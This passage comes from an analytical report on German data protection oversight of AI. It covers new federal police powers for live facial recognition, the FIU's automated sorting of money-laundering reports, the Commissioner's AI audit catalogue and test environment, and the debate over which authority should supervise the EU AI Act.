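The next government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, returned to the issue of internet searches. On 1 May 2026 it sent the Bundesrat a bill on digital investigative powers for the police, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2026). A separate bill would amend the Code of Criminal Procedure, and the Bundesrat's committees commented on it on 1 June in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (Bundesrat, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, its changes would allow biometric searches of publicly accessible pictures online.

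The coalition parties added live facial recognition separately, to the bill for a new Federal Police Act that the government had introduced in December 2025. Specht-Riemenschneider discussed the bill in No. 3.3.1 of the 34th report, where she criticised the use of spyware on people's devices and the limits on her own powers to order corrections. She did not mention facial recognition because it was added only after the report had appeared.

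The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), dated 8 July, contains the two new sections. Section 31b allows the police to use "biometric detection in real time" to look for people who pose an urgent danger to somebody's life or to state security, people they expect to commit terrorist offences, certain victims of crimes such as abduction, and missing persons in serious danger. This list is narrower than the AI Act's in one respect, since it has no general category for suspects in serious crimes already committed.

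The procedure has several safeguards:

- A local court has to order each use, for at most 72 hours at a time, though it can extend the order. In an emergency senior police officials may decide, but they must apply to the court within 24 hours.
- Two trained officers have to check every suggested match separately. One is enough if delay would be dangerous.
- The software may compare faces only with live images, and the police may not store data from a false match or pass the data on to third parties.
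- The police have to report each application and the court's decision to the Commissioner, without personal data, within three months of the ruling.

These rules provide the legal basis that Kelber had found missing. They only partly address his other concern, the error rate. The police must record the number of false positives, but section 31b sets no maximum.

Section 31a adopts the idea of the second Südkreuz trial. It allows software to look for movements that suggest a crime, such as punches, for objects that look like weapons, and for people who may need help because they are drunk, ill or suicidal. If officers confirm a danger, the software may mark the person and follow them across the video feeds. The section forbids using biometric identification to recognise these patterns and does not require a court order.

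DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) quotes Clara Bünger, a member of the Bundestag for the Left Party, who objected in the debate that a passenger pacing the platform because their train is two hours late may look like a pickpocket to the software. In the same article, Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy, a Berlin organisation, said that facial recognition more or less suspends anonymity in public. Markus Thiel, a law professor at the German Police University, accepted that the technology can seriously infringe basic rights but thought that the police needed it and that well-drafted rules could contain the risk.

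The government argued that real-time detection would improve safety in places people can hardly avoid. In a Bundestag speech printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 72-2* (2026), the Interior Ministry's speaker said that freedom is unthinkable without mobility and rejected the claim that the technology would not improve security. The same reasoning can count against the measure, because commuters who want to avoid the cameras may have no other way to get to work.

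Kolain's complaint about the procedure is harder to answer. The committee held its public hearing on the bill in January, months before the coalition added the AI powers. According to Kolain, the parliamentary groups did not ask the data protection commissioner about these powers either. Kelber had asked for a broad debate before any such step, and for experts to review police AI.

The Bundestag approved the bill in July, but too few members were present for the required absolute majority. It repeated the final vote by roll call on 25 September 2026, without a debate (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). This time the bill received the required majority, and the Bundesrat also agreed, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

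The act provides for a scientific evaluation of both powers, including their effectiveness and their effects on fundamental rights. The evaluation period begins two years after the police put a system into operation.

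## Checking AI in federal agencies and supervising the AI Act

The Commissioner also supervises federal bodies that have little to do with policing, such as the tax administration and the embassies, and some of them use AI too. In the BfDI's 32nd report (for 2023), Kelber wrote that he was encountering AI applications more and more often in his inspections. He cited a government answer to a parliamentary question as evidence of how widely federal authorities already used AI. However, the reports rarely describe individual systems in detail, and the fullest account concerns money laundering.

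### Sorting reports of suspected money laundering

The Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) is part of the customs administration. Banks and certain other businesses must report suspicious transactions to it, and it sends prosecutors the cases that look serious. In 2021 it received 298,507 new reports, far more than its staff could read. Unread reports stayed in its systems for long periods, although many concerned trivial matters or transactions that turned out to have no link to a crime.

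The FIU therefore introduced software called FIU-Analytics, which analyses incoming reports and gives staff automated predictions to help them sort the reports. Kelber's staff visited on 15 March 2023 for an explanation of the software. If it finds something conspicuous, an employee looks at the report. All other reports go into an "information pool" for three years. An employee reads one of these only if new information suggests a crime. Otherwise, the FIU deletes it unread at the end of the three years.

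Kelber supported automated sorting, partly because the old backlog had also led to innocent people's data being kept for too long, but he objected to the pool. The Money Laundering Act allows the FIU to process personal data only as far as its tasks require, and obliges it to delete data it no longer needs. Kelber argued that the FIU cannot know whether it needs a report if it doesn't know what is in it. The bank's suspicion is not enough, because the law places the duty on the FIU. Kelber issued a formal objection (*Beanstandung*), which declares a practice unlawful but does not itself force an authority to change it.

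The law requires the FIU to concentrate on the reports that matter most. Kelber did not think this could justify the pool. He concluded instead that the FIU should delete unremarkable reports and accept that it will miss some petty offences.

This would make the software's mistakes more serious, because the FIU can correct a wrong assessment in light of new evidence only while the report is still in the pool. Money launderers often split large sums into payments that look harmless individually, so the missed cases would not all be minor. Kelber did not discuss this problem or give figures on how often the software misses something. His argument about the people in the pool was stronger. They bear the whole risk of having their data stored for three years by a crime-fighting authority, even though nobody has found anything against them.

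The objection seems to have had some effect. Item 7.4.7 of the BfDI's 33rd report (for 2024) is titled "Löscherfolge bei der FIU" (deletion successes at the FIU).

In this case, as with the Federal Employment Agency's language model, the dispute was mainly about which data an authority may hold and use, and less about how good the software's predictions were. That focus is to be expected from a data protection authority, but the AI Act also requires its supervisors to look at accuracy and robustness.

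### An AI unit and an audit catalogue

Inspectors can use much of their normal procedure for AI, but some questions are new. The 32nd report's chapter on internal matters includes an item on a project group for AI strategy (No. 10.5). In 2024 a project group with members from many of the office's specialist units completed an audit catalogue for AI applications. The office also set up a separate AI unit in mid-2024, shortly before Specht-Riemenschneider took over, partly to keep the catalogue up to date as the law and the technology change.

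She describes the catalogue in No. 3.2.3 of the BfDI's 33rd report. It covers the AI system itself and the organisation around it, including who has which role. An inspection starts with a general profile: who is responsible for the system, what it is for, which groups of people it affects, and what its technical details and settings are. The inspectors then choose from a set of modules. She names their topics but not the individual questions, though the GDPR gives a good idea of what each must involve:

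1. **Legal basis.** The authority has to name the statute or other ground that permits the processing. Training a system and using it may need different ones.
2. **Internal supervision.** Inspectors look at whether the authority's own data protection procedures work. An internal data protection officer who hears about a system only after its launch cannot do much.
3. **Data subjects' rights.** People must be able to find out what data the application holds about them and have mistakes corrected. With a language model this runs into the deletion problem.
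4. **Outside providers.** Many authorities buy AI as a service. The provider may then process the data only on the authority's instructions, so it matters whether the company also wants to use them to improve its own product.
5. **Fairness and non-discrimination.** A system may treat groups differently without anybody having intended it, for example because its training data reflect past decisions.
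6. **Transparency, reliability and security.** These questions cover what people learn about the system, how dependable its results are and how well the authority protects it against attacks.

The catalogue overlaps considerably with the Hambach Declaration, but it is more useful to an inspector than a list of principles. The office examined FIU-Analytics before the catalogue was ready, but the general profile alone would have raised the main issue. The people affected include many whose transactions the software never found suspicious, and an inspector using the first module would ask what permits the FIU to keep their data.

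Inspectors can use the modules to adapt an inspection to a system's stage of development and most critical features. This saves time, but they may leave out a module that later proves important. Specht-Riemenschneider says her staff have already used the catalogue successfully in several areas. She doesn't name the areas, so outsiders cannot tell whether the catalogue has uncovered anything an ordinary inspection would have missed.

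### The test environment

In the introduction to the same report, she announced an "AI real-world laboratory" (*KI-Reallabor*) for 2025, in which developers could try out AI systems with her office's help before putting them into use. It was meant to complement the office's IT laboratory, where staff can trace where devices and apps send data.

By the BfDI's 34th report (for 2025), the plan had become ReguLab, a broader programme for data-driven technology. The Commissioner worked on it during 2025 and launched it in early 2026. Federal bodies, research institutions and companies can apply if their project faces a fundamental uncertainty in data protection law. She prefers projects whose results will help many others.

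A project goes through four phases. The office first selects participants and prepares a contract, then agrees a plan with them that sets goals and a timetable. In the third phase it follows the technical development and keeps assessing the legal position. Finally it publishes its findings. Specht-Riemenschneider chose health as the first focus, so AI projects may take part but get no priority.

Under ordinary supervision, inspectors often see a system only when changing it has become expensive. The programme may help with this problem, but an office that has spent months helping to design a product may find it harder to object to it later.

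### The AI Act in the reports

The idea that data protection authorities should supervise AI predates the recommendations in the activity reports. The joint European opinion of June 2021, which called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, also proposed these authorities as the national supervisors under the AI Act. The 30th report covers that year.

The member states agreed on their position in the Council on 6 December 2022, in the year covered by the 31st report. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two institutions then negotiated with the Commission. In No. 3.2.1 of the BfDI's 32nd report, Kelber called the slow progress unsurprising, since the law had to contain the dangers of AI without burdening developers with unnecessary bureaucracy. Police uses were among the most controversial points, and how to treat generative AI was still undecided. He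 welcomed several changes the Parliament had made, which he and his European colleagues had asked for in 2021.

He explained that the Act would sort AI systems into four levels of risk, much like the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid. Limited-risk systems would be subject only to transparency rules. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet data standards, document and log how the systems work, and make sure humans can oversee them.

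The Act also needed national authorities to enforce it. Kelber recommended that the legislature decide on them soon and make the best use of his office's expertise. He wanted enough time to build up the necessary resources before the Act entered into force.

The legislature had still not acted when the Act entered into force, and in the status table of the BfDI's 33rd report Specht-Riemenschneider called the recommendation all the more urgent. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but the first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025. Even if the government met the deadline, the bans would apply in Germany for six months without a designated authority to enforce them.

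Her new version of the recommendation differs slightly from Kelber's. He had asked the legislature to "use" the office's expertise, and she asks the legislature to "involve" that expertise. The summary at the top of the item describes the involvement of the data protection authorities in the Federal Network Agency's supervisory work as an open question, as if the choice of the Agency were more or less settled. In her introduction to the same report, however, she says she is firmly convinced that AI supervision belongs with the data protection authorities.

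### Who should supervise AI?

Her reasons are that these authorities already have the experts, are completely independent, and would not have to build expensive new structures. She adds that, with public money short, any other decision would need special justification.

Her office's work on AI is good evidence of its expertise. Her staff helped write the DSK's May 2024 guidance on using AI and led work on a further paper for manufacturers and operators. On her office's initiative, the EDPB commissioned two expert reports, one on people's rights over data in AI systems and one on how to detect and correct bias. The office also took part in the EDPB's work on ChatGPT and on Opinion 28/2024.

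But much of this expertise concerns personal data, while the AI Act is largely a product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, providers have to test and document it and, in most cases, put a CE mark on it. A market surveillance authority checks whether they have done so and can have a product taken off the market. The Federal Network Agency already does this for radio equipment, and it deals with companies throughout the country. Since 2024 it has also coordinated Germany's supervision of online platforms.

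Having data protection authorities supervise AI is difficult in Germany, because it has 18 of them and most companies answer to those of the states. When journalists asked Kelber's press office about ChatGPT in 2023, it could only refer them to the state commissioners and a DSK working group. Giving AI supervision to all 18 would let companies and citizens keep their usual contact, but the authorities might apply the AI Act differently. In No. 3.2.2 of the BfDI's 32nd report, Kelber warned against splitting up supervision and offered his own office as the national authority. That would have avoided the split, but it would have put private companies under an office with little experience of supervising them outside telecommunications and post. He also mentioned that other countries, above all France, planned to use their data protection authorities, but France has a single national one.

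Independence is a better argument for having data protection authorities enforce the AI Act. The GDPR forbids governments from instructing them, while ministries can direct the Federal Network Agency in much of its work. The AI Act requires its supervisors to act independently and impartially, which may be hard for an authority under a ministry that wants to promote the AI industry, or when the authority examines the government's own systems.

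The EU legislature partly accepted this. For high-risk systems used by the police, migration authorities and courts, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions of independence. For most other systems, member states can choose the supervisor. A government that wants the Agency to supervise police AI as well therefore has to exempt at least part of the Agency from ministerial instructions.

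The argument about costs is the weakest. In the same recommendation, Specht-Riemenschneider asks for an early decision so that the necessary structures can be built up, which doesn't fit well with the statement that no expensive ones are needed. The office was also short of staff. At the end of 2023 it had 327 employees for 424 posts, and Kelber complained about the competition for skilled workers. Its other work was growing too, with complaints from the public rising from about 2,500 in 2023 to over 5,300 in 2025, according to the BfDI's 34th report. Either authority would have had to expand, and Specht-Riemenschneider doesn't estimate which expansion would cost less.

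The Commissioner's case is convincing for AI in public authorities, where independence matters most and her office knows the institutions, but much less so for machinery or medical devices.

### The fallback demands

Specht-Riemenschneider also set out what the law should contain if another authority became the supervisor of the AI Act (33rd report, No. 3.2.1). First, she wanted the data protection authorities alone to judge whether the processing of personal data is lawful. She asked the legislature to make clear that this power covers the data protection rules in the AI Act. For example, Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, and Article 59 allows developers to reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest within an official test environment.

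Second, market surveillance authorities should involve the data protection authorities in any proceedings where personal data play a role, so that the two cannot reach contradictory decisions.

For example, the Federal Network Agency might tell a provider of software that ranks job applicants to check whether it disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. The provider would need data on ethnic origin for the check, but the data protection authority might forbid the use of such data because synthetic data would work just as well. The provider could not then obey both authorities. If they had talked first, the Agency could have asked for a check with synthetic data.

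The second demand is easy to defend, but the first goes further than existing case law. In July 2023 the European Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that the competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR if its own case requires it. But it must consult the data protection authorities and may not depart from a decision they have already made. If the same approach applies to AI supervision, the Agency could sometimes consider data protection questions itself. Sole responsibility would be clearer for companies, but the Agency might then have to wait for another authority before finishing its own case.

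### The government's bill

Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. The government wants to implement the AI Act through an AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (*KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz*). Specht-Riemenschneider still described it as a bill in the BfDI's 34th report, sent to the Bundestag on 6 May 2026. The bill names the Federal Network Agency as a market surveillance authority and the central contact point for the AI Act.

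The bill leaves the existing responsibilities of the data protection authorities unchanged. This meets part of her first demand, but the AI Act already says that it does not affect data protection law. She calls for close and structured cooperation between the authorities, which suggests that such cooperation was still missing. She does not report that the bill gives her office a right to take part in the Agency's proceedings.

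The AI Act does give her office some new powers, regardless of her recommendation. As an authority that protects fundamental rights, the office can see the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems if it needs them for its work. It can also request a technical test of such a system, which in a case like FIU-Analytics might show how often the software is wrong. The office must also be told about serious incidents, and it receives yearly summaries of how federal law enforcement uses remote biometric identification.

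The item on the AI Act no longer includes the claim that AI supervision belongs with the data protection authorities. Specht-Riemenschneider now argues that clear responsibilities will make Germany a better place for AI businesses. She still defends her remit elsewhere in the same report, saying in the opening interview that she is fighting "tooth and nail" against losing the supervision of the intelligence services.

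EDPB guidelines are meant to explain how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, for instance on transparency and automated decisions. Kelber's staff were working on them in 2023, and his successor's staff were still working on them in 2025, by then together with the European Commission.
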